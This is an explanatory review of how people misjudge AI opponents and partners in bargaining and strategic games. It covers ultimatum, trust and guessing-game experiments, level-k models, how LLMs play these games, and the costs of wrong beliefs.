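# How people misjudge AI opponents and partners in bargaining and games

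## Wrong beliefs, poor choices and changed preferences

People have played games of strategy against computers in laboratories since the 1960s. They now meet machines in markets as well, where algorithms compete with human sellers on price and bid against human advertisers. Chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind most current agents, can haggle over a price in ordinary sentences. In each setting, a person's earnings depend partly on what the machine does, and the person usually has to guess what that will be before acting. Researchers who study how people misjudge AI counterparts want to know where those guesses come from, how far off they are, and who loses when they are wrong. "Counterpart" here means the other player, whether rival or partner, human or machine.

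Most of the evidence comes from experimental economics, where participants play short games for real money. March (2019), in *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 90 experiments with computer players and found that people act more selfishly and more rationally towards computers than towards each other. This behaviour could have several causes, and telling them apart takes a little game theory. Someone who offers a machine less money than a person may have stopped caring about fairness, may expect the machine to settle for less, or may have made a mistake.

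### Four games

In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. When both players are human, proposers tend to offer around 40% of the sum, and responders usually refuse offers below 30%.

In the trust game, a trustor can keep some money or send it to a trustee. The experimenter multiplies whatever the trustor sends, usually by three, and the trustee decides how much to give back. In a two-choice version that Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021) describe in *Economic Games*, the trustor either keeps 3 or sends it. A trustee who receives the money either splits the total so that each player has 6 or keeps all 12.

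In the prisoner's dilemma, two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the version Thielmann and colleagues use, each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 1.

An auction sells an object to the highest bidder. The winner may pay their own bid or the second-highest one, and bids may be secret or open. When winners pay what they bid, each bidder wants to beat the next person by as little as possible, so they again have to guess what others will bid.

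A best response is the choice that earns a player the most given what the counterpart does. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is always the best response, because it earns 7 instead of 5 if the counterpart cooperates and 3 instead of 1 if the counterpart defects. In the trust game, the best response depends on the trustee. Keeping the money earns the trustor 3, while sending it earns 6 if the trustee shares and nothing otherwise, so a trustor who faces an AI needs to know whether it will share.

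A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others, so nobody gains by switching alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. For games played in turns, economists mostly use a stricter version, the subgame-perfect equilibrium, which they find by reasoning backwards from the last move. A trustee who cares only about money keeps all 12, and a trustor who foresees this never sends the 3. By the same reasoning, an ultimatum responder should accept any positive amount, so the proposer should offer the smallest positive amount possible.

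People often depart from these predictions when they play each other, and that alone does not make them irrational. As Thielmann and colleagues point out, game theory requires only that players have consistent preferences and act on them. Someone who gives up money to help another can be rational. An AI does not have to play the equilibrium either, so what a particular machine does is a better standard than the equilibrium for judging whether a person has misjudged it.

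### One low offer, three explanations

Take a proposer with £10 who offers a person £5 and an AI £2.

Suppose the proposer expects the AI to accept £2, but it refuses anything under £4. The proposer has made a belief error, which is a wrong expectation about how the counterpart will play. If the AI would accept £2, the proposer's expectation is correct.

Alternatively, the proposer might expect the AI to refuse anything under £4 but still offer £2, because they misread the rules or didn't work out that trying to save £2 would lose them the £6 they would keep by offering £4. This is a choice error, meaning that the choice is not a best response to the player's own belief.

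The remaining possibility is a preference change, in which someone cares less, or differently, about the counterpart's earnings because it is a machine. For example, a proposer might think a person and a machine would both accept £2, but offer the person £5 because that seems fair and the machine £2 because they see no reason to be fair to a program. If the machine accepts, the proposer keeps £8 and has made no mistake.

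Distinguishing wrong beliefs, poor choices and changed preferences requires some measurement besides the offers players make. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 participants bargain over 12 points in groups of three. They labelled some players "AI", although humans made every decision. When players labelled "human" faced one opponent of each kind, they opened by offering 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". Godazgar and colleagues leave open how much of that gap reflects strategic expectations and how much reflects a lower moral standing for the "AI".

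The obvious way to tell wrong beliefs from poor choices is to ask players what they expect their counterpart to do, often paying them for accuracy. Experimenters can then compare the stated belief with what the counterpart actually does to find belief errors, and with the player's own choice to find choice errors.

Choice errors are very common even when all the players are human. Wolff and Folli (2024), in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low*, list earlier experiments in which players chose the best response to their own stated beliefs between 52% and 89% of the time. The 89% comes from games with only two options, where random choice would score 50%. Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games*, tested whether these apparent errors reflect concern for the other player, which a calculation based on the player's own money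 would miss. In each of eight games, 100 participants ranked the possible pairs of payoffs, stated their beliefs, and then chose among three options with their earlier answers still on the screen. Counting only the player's own money, 54% of choices were best responses, compared with 57% when counting the rankings. Among participants who disliked unequal outcomes, the rate rose from 54% to 61%, so the rankings did capture real preferences, but preferences explain little of the failure overall. If four in ten choices against an AI don't fit the players' beliefs, the AI may not be the reason, since similar rates occur when people play each other.

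The belief a player reports may not be the one the player acted on. In the experiments in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, participants appeared to pay more attention to the counterpart's incentives when they stated a belief than when they chose a move. Wolff and Folli's model could explain such a mismatch. In it, a player holds a range of possible beliefs and draws one each time they make a decision or answer a question. When Wolff and Folli asked participants the same question twice, seven seconds apart and with no new information, the answers often differed. Their participants played against records of human choices, but the model should also apply to play against AI. People are likely to be unsure what an unfamiliar AI will do, so some apparent choice errors against machines may arise because players draw one belief when they choose and another when they report.

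Researchers can call a belief about an AI wrong only if they also record what the AI does. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) did this for a number-guessing game by giving early versions of ChatGPT and Claude (GPT-3.5 and Claude 2) the same task as the participants, and paying participants according to the chatbots' actual answers. A belief that is wrong about one model may be right about its successor, so this measurement goes out of date quickly.

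Testing for changed preferences requires a different method, which is to vary whether a person (the human beneficiary) receives what the AI player earns. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) did this while participants chose between a selfish and a more generous division. The counterpart had no move left to make, so participants did not need to predict its behaviour. The sharing rate was 30% towards a fellow human and about 24% towards a machine that earned for a person. It fell to between 9% and 14% when no person got the machine's earnings or the instructions did not say who did.

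Von Schenk and colleagues also put a number on the preference. For a player who is ahead of the counterpart, and leaving aside any wish to return a favour or a slight, their model reads

satisfaction = (1 − β) × own earnings + β × counterpart's earnings.

A change in preferences is a shift in β, which measures how much people will give up to raise the other side's earnings. β was estimated at 0.35 towards humans, meaning that people would give up about 53 pence to raise the other's earnings by £1. It was about 0.25 towards machines whose earnings went to a person, and roughly zero towards machines whose earnings went to nobody. Most of the drop therefore disappears when a person stands to gain, though a gap of about six percentage points in sharing between humans and machines remained even when the money went to a person either way.

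Of the 160 earlier studies whose instructions von Schenk and colleagues checked, 132 did not mention what happened to the machine's earnings, and participants made assumptions that suited them. Among people who had just played without this information, 42% said that nobody received the money, compared with 18% of people who only read the instructions. This belief may be false, but it concerns where the money goes and has no bearing on how the machine will play. It affects people's preferences by making selfishness easier to justify.

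Pairing people with computers whose earnings go to no other participant can also reveal choice errors. In a public good game, each member of a group can keep their money or pay into a common pot, which helps the others at the giver's expense. In the experiments that March reviewed, contributions fall by about half when computers replace the other players. Researchers usually attribute the drop to concern for others and the remaining contributions to confusion, since these benefit no other participant. This interpretation is a bit too simple, because the experimenter keeps the computers' earnings and a few participants may want to be kind to the experimenter.

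### What a wrong guess costs

A belief can be badly wrong and cost nothing. The cost of misjudgement is what the best response to the counterpart's real play would have earned, minus what the player earned:

C = π(r, s) − π(a, s)

where π is the player's earnings, s the counterpart's real play, r the best response to it and a the choice the player made. If the player's belief is also on record, the cost splits in two. Let b be the best response to that belief. Then

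C = [π(r, s) − π(b, s)] + [π(b, s) − π(a, s)].

The first bracket is the loss from the wrong belief, which is never negative. The second is the loss from the poor choice, which can be negative because a poor choice sometimes cancels out the effect of a wrong belief.

Fudenberg and Levine (1997), in *Measuring Players' Losses in Experimental Games*, applied the same kind of measure to games between people, judging choices against the true distribution of opponents' play. Average losses ranged from $0.03 to $0.64 per player, with stakes of $2 to $30. We should expect small losses if people take more care when more is at stake, and Alempaki and colleagues did find that poor choices became rarer as the losses from them grew.

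A simple purchase shows how wrong beliefs about an AI can cost a buyer money. A buyer values a good at 100 and makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer to an AI seller, which accepts any price at or above a hidden minimum. The buyer thinks this minimum is equally likely to lie anywhere between L and 100. The buyer therefore expects an offer of p to succeed with probability (p − L)/(100 − L), for a gain of 100 − p if it does. A higher offer is more likely to succeed but leaves a smaller gain, and the buyer's expected gain is greatest at p = (100 + L)/2, halfway between L and 100.

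Suppose the true minimum, L, is 60. A buyer who believes L = 60 offers 80, while one who overestimates the AI seller's toughness and believes L = 80 offers 90. The seller accepts either offer, so the second buyer pays 10 more.

Now suppose the seller's true minimum is 70, but the buyer thinks it is somewhere between 20 and 60. The buyer offers 60, believing the seller is certain to accept. The seller refuses, and the two sides lose a deal worth 30 to them together.

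| Where the buyer thinks the minimum lies | True minimum | Offer | Buyer earns | Best response earns | Cost of misjudgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 100 | 60 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 80 to 100 | 60 | 90 | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| 20 to 60 | 70 | 60 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The first buyer loses 20 only because they don't know where in the range the seller stands. The second buyer loses 30, but only 10 of that comes from overrating the machine.

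The second and third buyers lose the same amount. If a buyer overrates the seller's toughness, the trade still happens, and the money the buyer loses goes to the seller or whoever collects the seller's earnings. Nobody gets the money if the buyer underrates the seller's toughness, because the deal fails. A company that runs such a seller therefore has a reason to encourage buyers to overrate the seller's toughness, but not to underrate it.

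Luck also matters, because a single encounter can make the same error look expensive or free. Had the third buyer met a seller with a minimum of 60, the offer of 60 would have been perfect. Averaging over many sellers makes the error look less severe. If AI sellers had minimums spread evenly between 60 and 100, a buyer who always offered 80 would earn an average of 10 per attempt, and one who wrongly offered 90 would earn 7.5. The higher offer gives away money on some sales but wins others that the lower offer would have lost.

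The formula counts only money, so it can mistake a change in preferences for better judgement. A proposer who knowingly gives a person £5 when £3 would have been enough has a measured cost of £2 despite misjudging nothing. If the same proposer gives an AI £3, the lowest amount it will accept, the measured cost is zero. The proposer seems to have become better at the game, when they simply care less about the AI's earnings than the person's. Some of the extra rationality that March found in play against computers may therefore be greater selfishness.

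### What participants know and whom they face

What anyone can learn from an experiment depends on what the researchers told participants about the counterpart and what kind of counterpart participants really faced. In *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, Ferraz and Houf (2026) call the two resulting effects the information effect and the opponent effect. An information effect is the change in behaviour that a description causes while the counterpart's real play stays the same. An opponent effect is the change in behaviour or outcome that the counterpart's real play causes while the description stays the same. A company can alter an information effect by rewording a notice, whereas an opponent effect is specific to a particular system and may disappear with the next version.

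Comparing people who know they are playing a human with people who know they are playing an AI mixes the effect of that knowledge with the effect of how the opponent plays. Ferraz and Houf separated the two in a live auction by using each of two descriptions with both human and AI opponents. They told some participants only that they faced "an opponent" and others that they had an even chance of facing a human or an AI. Both descriptions were true whichever opponent a participant faced. Godazgar and colleagues instead told participants that human players were AI, which isolates the effect of the information but requires deception. Many experimental economists refuse to use deception, and March's review excluded studies that did.

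In a single round of the ultimatum game, the proposer makes an offer before the AI acts, so the AI's actual play can change what the proposer earns but not what the proposer offers. Any difference in offers must come from what the proposer knew or assumed beforehand. Over thirty rounds, the AI's behaviour also influences the person's later choices. The effects of prior beliefs and of the AI's behaviour are then hard to separate without a crossed design, which varies the two independently.

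Another limitation is that in most of the 90 older experiments March reviewed, the instructions explained the computer's strategy in detail. This gives researchers tight control but leaves little room for belief errors, because participants don't have to guess the strategy. These studies are good evidence about preferences and choice errors, but much weaker evidence about how people behave when they meet an AI sales agent and know only that it is an AI.

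Some machines are easier to predict than others. A fixed-rule player follows instructions that a programmer wrote in advance. About half of the studies in March's review used computers that played an equilibrium strategy, and others used simple types such as a bargainer who always makes the same demand. A fixed rule can still respond to what happens in the game. For example, tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. But the rule itself never changes, so a person can work it out given enough rounds.

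Some AI players keep adjusting their strategy during a game, so a person's belief about one may be right in the first round and wrong by the twentieth, partly because of what the person did in between. Other systems learn only before play. Ferraz and Houf trained their two auction agents on records of human bidding and then froze them. To the person on the other side, such an agent is in effect a fixed rule that nobody can read.

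LLM players are the hardest to describe accurately. No programmer writes their bargaining strategy line by line, and their play can change with the wording of the prompt, the version of the model and what the counterpart types. Under one set of instructions, the "real play" in the cost formula is a range of possible responses, which a researcher has to estimate by running the model many times. March's review dates from 2019, before people could bargain with chatbots of this kind, so its evidence on how people react to the word "computer" is safer to apply to LLMs than its evidence on how well people play against computers.

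## Guessing how deeply an AI opponent reasons

In many games, the best move depends on how many steps ahead the other side is thinking. A person who thinks an AI reasons perfectly will play differently from one who expects it to choose more or less at random. Economists often study such expectations with a guessing game in which each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average of all the numbers wins a prize. Players who tie share the prize.

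Preferences matter much less here than in the ultimatum game, because even a player who doesn't care about a machine's earnings has to work out what number it will choose. If people guess differently against an AI, it is most likely because they expect it to play differently.

### Level-k and cognitive hierarchy

The average guess can't be above 100, so the target, two-thirds of the average, can't be above 67, and nobody has a good reason to guess higher than that. If everyone sees this, the target can't be above about 44. If everyone sees that too, it can't be above 30, and the limit keeps falling until only zero is left. The game's Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose zero.

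People seldom reason all the way to zero. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) collects the main results from human players. In an influential early experiment (Nagel, 1995), students guessed 36.7 on average, and none chose zero. Even audiences at game theory conferences averaged about 19.

The level-k model explains such guesses by supposing that people stop after a few steps. A level-0 player doesn't reason about the others at all and picks at random, which gives an average of 50. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and guesses two-thirds of 50, or 33. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1 and guesses 22. In general, a level-k player best-responds to level k − 1, so in a large group the guess is

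xₖ = (2/3) × xₖ₋₁ = 50 × (2/3)ᵏ.

The next two guesses are 15 and 10, and the series approaches zero without reaching it. Nagel's average of 36.7 is close to level 1, although a mix of players at different levels could produce the same average.

One odd feature of the model is that a level-3 player believes everybody else is at level 2, when some of them are surely lower. Camerer, Ho and Chong changed this assumption in their cognitive hierarchy model of 2004. Their level-k player believes that the others are spread over all the levels below k, in the right proportions. If f(h) is the share of the population at level h, the player believes that the share is

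gₖ(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)]

and guesses two-thirds of the average that this mixture implies:

xₖ = (2/3) × [gₖ(0) x₀ + gₖ(1) x₁ + … + gₖ(k − 1) xₖ₋₁].

Researchers usually assume that the levels follow a Poisson distribution, f(h) = e^(−τ) τ^h / h!, where τ is the average level in the population. Suppose τ is 1.5, so there are one and a half times as many level-1 players as level-0 players. A level-2 player then expects 40% of the others to average 50 and 60% to guess 33, for an overall average of 40. The level-2 player therefore guesses 27. Levels 3 and 4 guess 24 and 23, and even the deepest reasoners guess no lower than about 22.

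*Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) combines the two models in a single formula by multiplying each f(h) by p^(k − h). When p is 1, the formula gives the cognitive hierarchy model. As p approaches zero, it approaches the level-k model, in which the player considers only those one level down.

The level-k and cognitive hierarchy models differ over what a very clever player would do. In the level-k model, deeper reasoning always means a lower guess, while in the cognitive hierarchy model, a player who understands people well guesses in the low twenties, because most people don't reason very far. A perfect reasoner who faces ordinary people should therefore not choose zero. Someone who expects an AI to choose zero must believe both that it can find the equilibrium and that it expects its opponents to play it.

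### Ability and belief

A guess of 33 may come from someone who can't think past the first step, or from someone who could go further but expects the others to guess at random. Researchers who observe only the guess can't tell which.

Researchers can separate players' reasoning ability from their beliefs about opponents by changing the opponents and keeping the game the same. In *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels* (2012), Agranov, Potamites and colleagues found that participants guessed lower against graduate students than against undergraduates. The rules were the same, so the difference must come from what participants believed about their opponents.

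Alaoui and Penta set out a theory of how the two fit together in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (2016). In their account, a player takes another step of reasoning only if its expected benefit outweighs the mental effort, which sets a limit on how deep that player will go in a particular game. The player then considers how far the opponent is likely to get. Roughly,

observed level = min(own limit, level expected of the opponent + 1).

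Alaoui and Penta tested this with students who played for different stakes against opponents from different groups. The students played at higher levels when outwitting the opponent paid more, and when they considered the opponent's group more sophisticated.

The formula implies that facing an AI won't change everyone's guess. A player who can manage only two steps of reasoning never guesses below 22. If this player is told that the opponent is a powerful AI, they may well believe it will reason much further, but they can't work out where that reasoning leads, so their guess stays at 22. Experiments between people fit this pattern. According to the review by Alekseenko and colleagues, Gill and Prowse found that people who did well on a test of cognitive ability responded better to their opponents' ability, while Fehr and Huck found that people below a certain threshold didn't adjust at all.

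A belief about a machine can also make people reason less deeply. Coricelli and Nagel, in *Neural correlates of depth of strategic reasoning in medial prefrontal cortex* (2009), had people play guessing games inside a brain scanner, sometimes against other people and sometimes against a computer that they knew picked at random. One step of reasoning is enough against such a computer. Participants classed as high-level reasoners used more steps against people than against the computer. Low-level reasoners treated both alike, as if the people were picking at random too.

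People facing a chatbot have to guess its strategy, and they may find this no harder than guessing a person's. Alekseenko and colleagues describe an experiment by Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper in which 72% of participants felt they could predict a game theorist's moves better than a granny's, and the same share preferred the game theorist as an opponent. If people think of an AI as a kind of game theorist, they may be both impressed by it and confident about what it will do.

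### Students against ChatGPT and Claude

Barak and Costa-Gomes tested what people expect from chatbots in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*. In April 2024, 72 university students, mostly from quantitative subjects other than economics, played the guessing game in groups of three for a prize of £3. Each student first played several versions against other students and later played one against ChatGPT and Claude. They learned no results until the end.

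The average guess fell from 29 against students to 23 against the chatbots. The number of students who chose zero rose from 3 (4.2%) to 11 (15.3%). Half the students guessed lower against the chatbots, by an average of 18 points, while more than a third guessed higher, by an average of 7. Without the zeros, the averages were 30.5 and 27.2, and the difference was only marginally significant.

Barak and Costa-Gomes then asked the students to explain their choices. Of the 11 who chose zero, six said the chatbots could reason their way to it or would already know similar problems. Four others expected the chatbots to cooperate, so that everyone would choose the same number and share the prize. This is a strange expectation in a game with a fixed prize, because cooperation creates no extra money. Any shared number would split the prize equally, but zero is the only one that gives no player a reason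 to switch. If everyone chose 25, for example, each player could do better by going slightly lower.

The explanations are suggestive, but the students gave them after choosing and earned nothing for accuracy. Barak and Costa-Gomes paid students for predicting what other students would do, but didn't ask them to predict what the chatbots would do. They therefore have much better evidence about what the students chose than about what they believed. The instructions also called the chatbots "advanced", which may have suggested a low number to some students.

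The order of play is a more serious problem. Every student faced people first and chatbots later, so some may have guessed lower against the chatbots because they had thought about the game for longer. In three of the four sessions, the matching game against people came in the fourth or fifth round, which left less room for such learning. In the remaining session it came first. Without that session, the difference in average guesses shrinks from 6 points to 4 and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.153). The rise in zeros, from 5.6% to 16.7%, is closer to significance but also misses the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.066).

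Barak and Costa-Gomes also conclude that the students who were best at strategic reasoning drove the shift. To count as high-ability, a student had to (1) choose zero in at least one two-player version, where zero can never lose, (2) find a winning number when the opponents' choices were already known, and (3) make a choice that fitted their own predictions about other students. Twelve students met these criteria, but the group has 17 members in the statistical comparison with everyone else. Of the 11 students who chose zero, four were high-ability according to one percentage and six according to the list of explanations. These figures are too inconsistent to establish the conclusion, though it is plausible that people who can find the equilibrium are the ones who play it against an AI.

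Choosing zero can also make sense regardless of how well chatbots reason. If two opponents both guess c and the third player guesses zero, the target is 4c/9, which is closer to zero than to c. Zero therefore wins, or ties if c is also zero. Against two people who guess 20 and 50, zero loses to 20. A student who expected the chatbots to think alike would have been right to choose zero, even without knowing what they would guess. No student's reported explanation included this full argument, although one student expected the chatbots to cooperate at least with each other.

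Other experiments have mixed results on whether people adjust to AI. Di Cagno and Lin (2025), in *How do individuals interact with AI advisor in strategic reasoning*, had people play the guessing game against participants advised by an AI. People overestimated the AI's abilities, which led them to reason at higher levels themselves. The opponents were still human, but the effect was in the same direction as Barak and Costa-Gomes's.

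Most of the strategies people submitted barely changed when LLMs joined the tournaments in *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026). The game was a version of Colonel Blotto in which each player divides 100 campaign trips among nine states, wins every state where they make more trips than the opponent, and wins the match by taking more states. In autumn 2025, 222 people submitted strategies for up to three tournaments and could submit a different one each time. The first tournament had only human entrants, the second added some LLMs, and the third had as many LLM strategies as human ones.

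The difference between the games may explain this. In the guessing game, someone who thinks the opponent is clever knows to guess lower, because more reasoning leads to a lower number. In Colonel Blotto, every division of the troops loses to some other division, so believing the AI is clever doesn't tell a player what to do. The participants may have had views about LLMs that they couldn't turn into a strategy. The prizes were also small, mainly a signed popular science book, which gave people little reason to work out three different answers.

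### What the wrong belief cost

Barak and Costa-Gomes had put the same problem to GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 two months earlier, and both chatbots answered 50 rather than zero. The level-k model assigns 50 to someone who doesn't reason about the other players at all. Claude's stated reason was that 50 balanced the risk of going too high against the risk of going too low. ChatGPT's was a strategy it called the "centipede game", which is the name of a different game.

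The students who expected zero were therefore wrong by 50 points, about as wrong as they could have been. But they still won. Suppose a person guesses x, which is below 50, against m opponents who all guess 50. The target is

T = (2/3) × (x + 50m) / (m + 1).

The person wins if T is closer to x than to 50, which means that it lies below the midpoint, (x + 50)/2. Rearranging gives

x > 50(m − 3) / (3m − 1).

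With two opponents, a guess below 50 wins if it is above −10, so every guess from 0 to 49 wins. A guess of zero produces a target of 22, which is closer to 0 than to the opponents' guess of 50. The best response and the zero guess both earned £3, so misjudging the opponents cost no money.

This result depends on group size. In a small group, each player's guess has a lot of weight in the average, so a very low guess also lowers the target. This effect weakens with more opponents guessing 50.

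| Opponents guessing 50 | Target if the person guesses 0 | Whole numbers that win outright | Earned by guessing 0 | Cost of misjudgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.2 | 0 to 49 | £3 | £0 |
| 3 | 25.0 | 1 to 49 | £0.75 | £2.25 |
| 4 | 26.7 | 5 to 49 | £0 | £3 |
| 8 | 29.6 | 11 to 49 | £0 | £3 |

A player who guesses zero against three chatbots ties with all of them and gets a quarter of the prize, but against four or more, the player loses and the chatbots split the prize. The lower limit for a winning guess rises with the number of opponents but never exceeds 17. Guesses of 33 and 22 would win in groups of any size, so someone who took the chatbots for ordinary, slightly careless players and guessed either number would have won.

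Earnings in the three-player game don't show whether the students who chose zero understood chatbots well, because the game would have paid the same £3 for almost any belief. This also makes guesses harder to interpret, because a student who expected both chatbots to say 50 could sensibly have chosen 40, 23 or 0.

### How LLMs reason in these games

GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 were not unusual for their time. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* reports that early LLM agents played the guessing game between level 0 and level 1, lower than most human groups. Later models guess much lower numbers. Alekseenko and colleagues gave five models from 2024 and 2025 the instructions from classic human experiments, with 50 runs for each. In the game where Nagel's students averaged 36.7, the models' averages ranged from 2.8 for Llama 4 Maverick to 22.2 for GPT-4o mini.

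The models also responded to descriptions of their opponents. In an 18-player game, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose 23 on average against first-year students and 7 against a conference audience. However, Alekseenko and colleagues had told each model that it had the same skills and education as its opponents, so their results partly show how models imitate students. In the two-player game, the lower number always wins, so zero can never lose, but the five models still averaged between 19 and 26 against first-year students.

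Larger models tend to guess lower, though not always. Among older Llama models in the same study, the average guess fell from 53 for the smallest to 18 for the largest. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found a similar trend in the Qwen 2.5 family, with exceptions at two sizes, including the largest, which guessed about 44 every time. Repeated runs of a single model clustered around one or two numbers, while people's guesses spread over several levels. Someone who faces many copies of one model instead of a crowd of people will therefore probably make the same mistake about every copy if they misjudge one.

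Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, tested 28 models with the other players described as humans, as other AI models, and as AI models "like you". For 21 models, the guesses clearly depended on the description, and the typical guess was 20 against humans and 0 against other AIs. For 12 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median guess against AIs was exactly 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5's guess fell from 20 against humans to 9 against AIs.

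Most of the models that ignored the description were older or smaller, and the median guesses of three of them matched levels 0, 1 and 2 of the level-k model. However their opponents were described, GPT-3.5's median guess was 50, Claude 3 Haiku's was 33 and Claude 3.5 Haiku's was 22. GPT-3.5's median comes from 50 runs per description, so the guess of 50 that Barak and Costa-Gomes got from ChatGPT was probably not a fluke.

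Kim interprets the lower guesses against AIs as a form of self-awareness. A simpler explanation is that the models learned from human writing that computers are more logical than people. For most of the 21 models, the median guess was the same against AIs in general as against AIs "like you", and average guesses differed by only about one point. Either way, the models' guesses appear to reflect the same assumption the students made, that an AI will reason its way to zero.

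The guessing game may also overstate how deeply the models reason. Its solution and the usual human guesses appear in many textbooks and articles, so a model might repeat a good answer from them without working it out. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, therefore built games with unfamiliar numbers in which each level of reasoning leads to a different move. In one of them, two players each ask for an amount between 50 and 70 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly 2 less than the other gets a bonus of 24, and one who asks for exactly 1 less gets a bonus of 8. A level-0 player asks for the maximum, 70. A level-1 player asks for 68, which earns 92 with the bonus if the other player asks for 70. The request falls by 2 with each further level, until it reaches 50 at level 10.

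When Zhang and Sarkar told the models how deeply the opponent reasoned, three of the four made exactly the right move in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, often stopped one step short but was within one level of the right answer at least 91% of the time. These trials went up to level 10, while people reach about level 4 at most in comparable experiments that Zhang and Sarkar cite.

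The models did much worse in some games when they had to work out the opponent's level from 30 of its past moves. Accuracy stayed above 80% in the game with the bonuses, but fell to between 10% and 18% in an auction where losing bidders also pay, and below 3% in a game where two players claim shares of a fixed sum. Reasoning many steps ahead and recognising how far someone else reasons are separate skills, and the models were much more reliable at the first. People who expect an AI to work out how they reason after a few rounds may be overestimating it.

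The same gap may help to explain why better models don't reliably beat people. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) entered 20 models in recorded human sessions of the guessing game. The best win rate was 17%, shared by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, a much older model without step-by-step reasoning. Claude Opus 5 won 16% of its sessions and GPT-5.6 Sol 10%, so newer models had no clear advantage in this comparison. Win rates depend on group size, so these figures are more useful for comparing models than for judging whether 17% is good. To win against people, a player has to reason one step beyond the average person and then stop.

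In the Colonel Blotto tournaments, human strategies took all the top ten places, and people won 4.63 states per match in the third tournament compared with 4.37 for LLMs. More than a quarter of the LLM strategies spread their trips almost evenly, which Dagaev and colleagues class as level 0. But the LLM average includes some very small models. Strategies from Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models, averaged 294 out of a possible 413 points, compared with about 207 for all entrants. The claim in the paper's title that "Humans outperform LLMs" is true of the two groups as a whole, but it would be a poor guide for someone facing one of the stronger models.

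### Whether the belief has become more accurate

In early 2024, people who expected a chatbot to choose zero were badly wrong. By late 2025, the same guess would have been right for many leading models told they were playing other AIs, but about 20 points too low for models told they were playing humans. The guess became more accurate because the models changed, since the students already expected zero when GPT-3.5 was answering 50.

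Newer models also change which mistakes cost money. The table compares a guess of 23, the students' average against the chatbots, with a guess of zero. It uses the three-player game with its £3 prize and assumes that both LLMs give the same answer.

| Both LLMs guess | A guess of 23 earns | A guess of 0 earns | Best response earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did | £3 | £3 | £3 |
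| 20, typical in late 2025 against humans | £0 | £3 | £3 |
| 0, typical in late 2025 against AIs | £0 | £1 | £1 |

A student who guessed 23 lost nothing by underrating or overrating the older chatbots, but the same guess costs £3 or £1 against the newer ones. A person in this game now has to know whether the models are reasoning about human opponents or about each other, and can't tell from the label "AI". Barak and Costa-Gomes told their chatbots only that the other players were anonymous, so a newer model in the same position might guess as it would against humans, as it would against other models, or somewhere in between.

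Zero is still the best guess in every row, but again only because the group is so small. Against eight LLMs that all guess 20, a player who chose zero would lose, and only guesses from 5 to 19 would win.

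## Attributing intentions and foresight to an AI

In the guessing game, a player only needs to know how far the counterpart will reason. In games of trust and cooperation, players also need to know what the counterpart is trying to achieve, which they usually have to infer from its behaviour. Psychologists use the terms mentalising and theory of mind for inferring another agent's goals, beliefs or feelings in order to predict what it will do. A person who has shared money five times in a row probably has some reason to go on sharing, but a program may have done so only because its programmer set it to share five times.

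### Inferring a counterpart's type

Researchers often model mentalising with Bayes' rule, a formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. The person starts with a list of types that the counterpart might be, such as friendly or selfish, and gives each a probability, called the prior. After each move, the person asks how likely each type was to make it (the likelihood). Types that made the move likely gain probability at the expense of the others:

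P(type | move) = P(move | type) × P(type) / Σₜ [P(move | t) × P(t)]

where the sum covers every type t on the list. The person then predicts the next move by averaging over the types, and chooses the best response to that prediction. The updated belief serves as the prior for the next round.

Take the two-choice trust game again, where keeping the money earns 3 and sending it earns either 6 or nothing. Suppose a person plays nine rounds with an AI that will share in the first five and keep everything after that. The person doesn't know this rule and considers two equally likely types, a well-meaning AI that shares 90% of the time and a selfish one that shares 30% of the time. At first the chance of sharing looks like 60%, so sending is worth 3.6 on average and the person sends. The AI shares, and the probability that it is well-meaning rises to

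(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 75%.

| After round | AI's move | Probability that it is well-meaning | Expected earnings from sending again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 50% | 3.6 |
| 1 | Shares | 75% | 4.5 |
| 5 | Shares | 99.6% | 5.4 |
| 6 | Keeps | 97% | 5.3 |
| 7 | Keeps | 83% | 4.8 |
| 8 | Keeps | 41% | 3.3 |
| 9 | Keeps | 9% | 2.1 |

The person is almost certain of the AI's goodwill just before it stops sharing, and mistakes the first loss for a lapse. Until the AI has kept the money four times, sending still looks better to the person than keeping. Over the nine rounds the person earns 30, which is less than the 42 from the best response to the AI's rule but more than the 27 from never trusting the AI.

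The person did the arithmetic correctly but mistakenly left out one type, a machine that shares five times and then stops. Leaving it out gave it a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise. If the person had given it a 2% chance at the start and split the rest equally between the other two types, they would have stopped sending after two losses.

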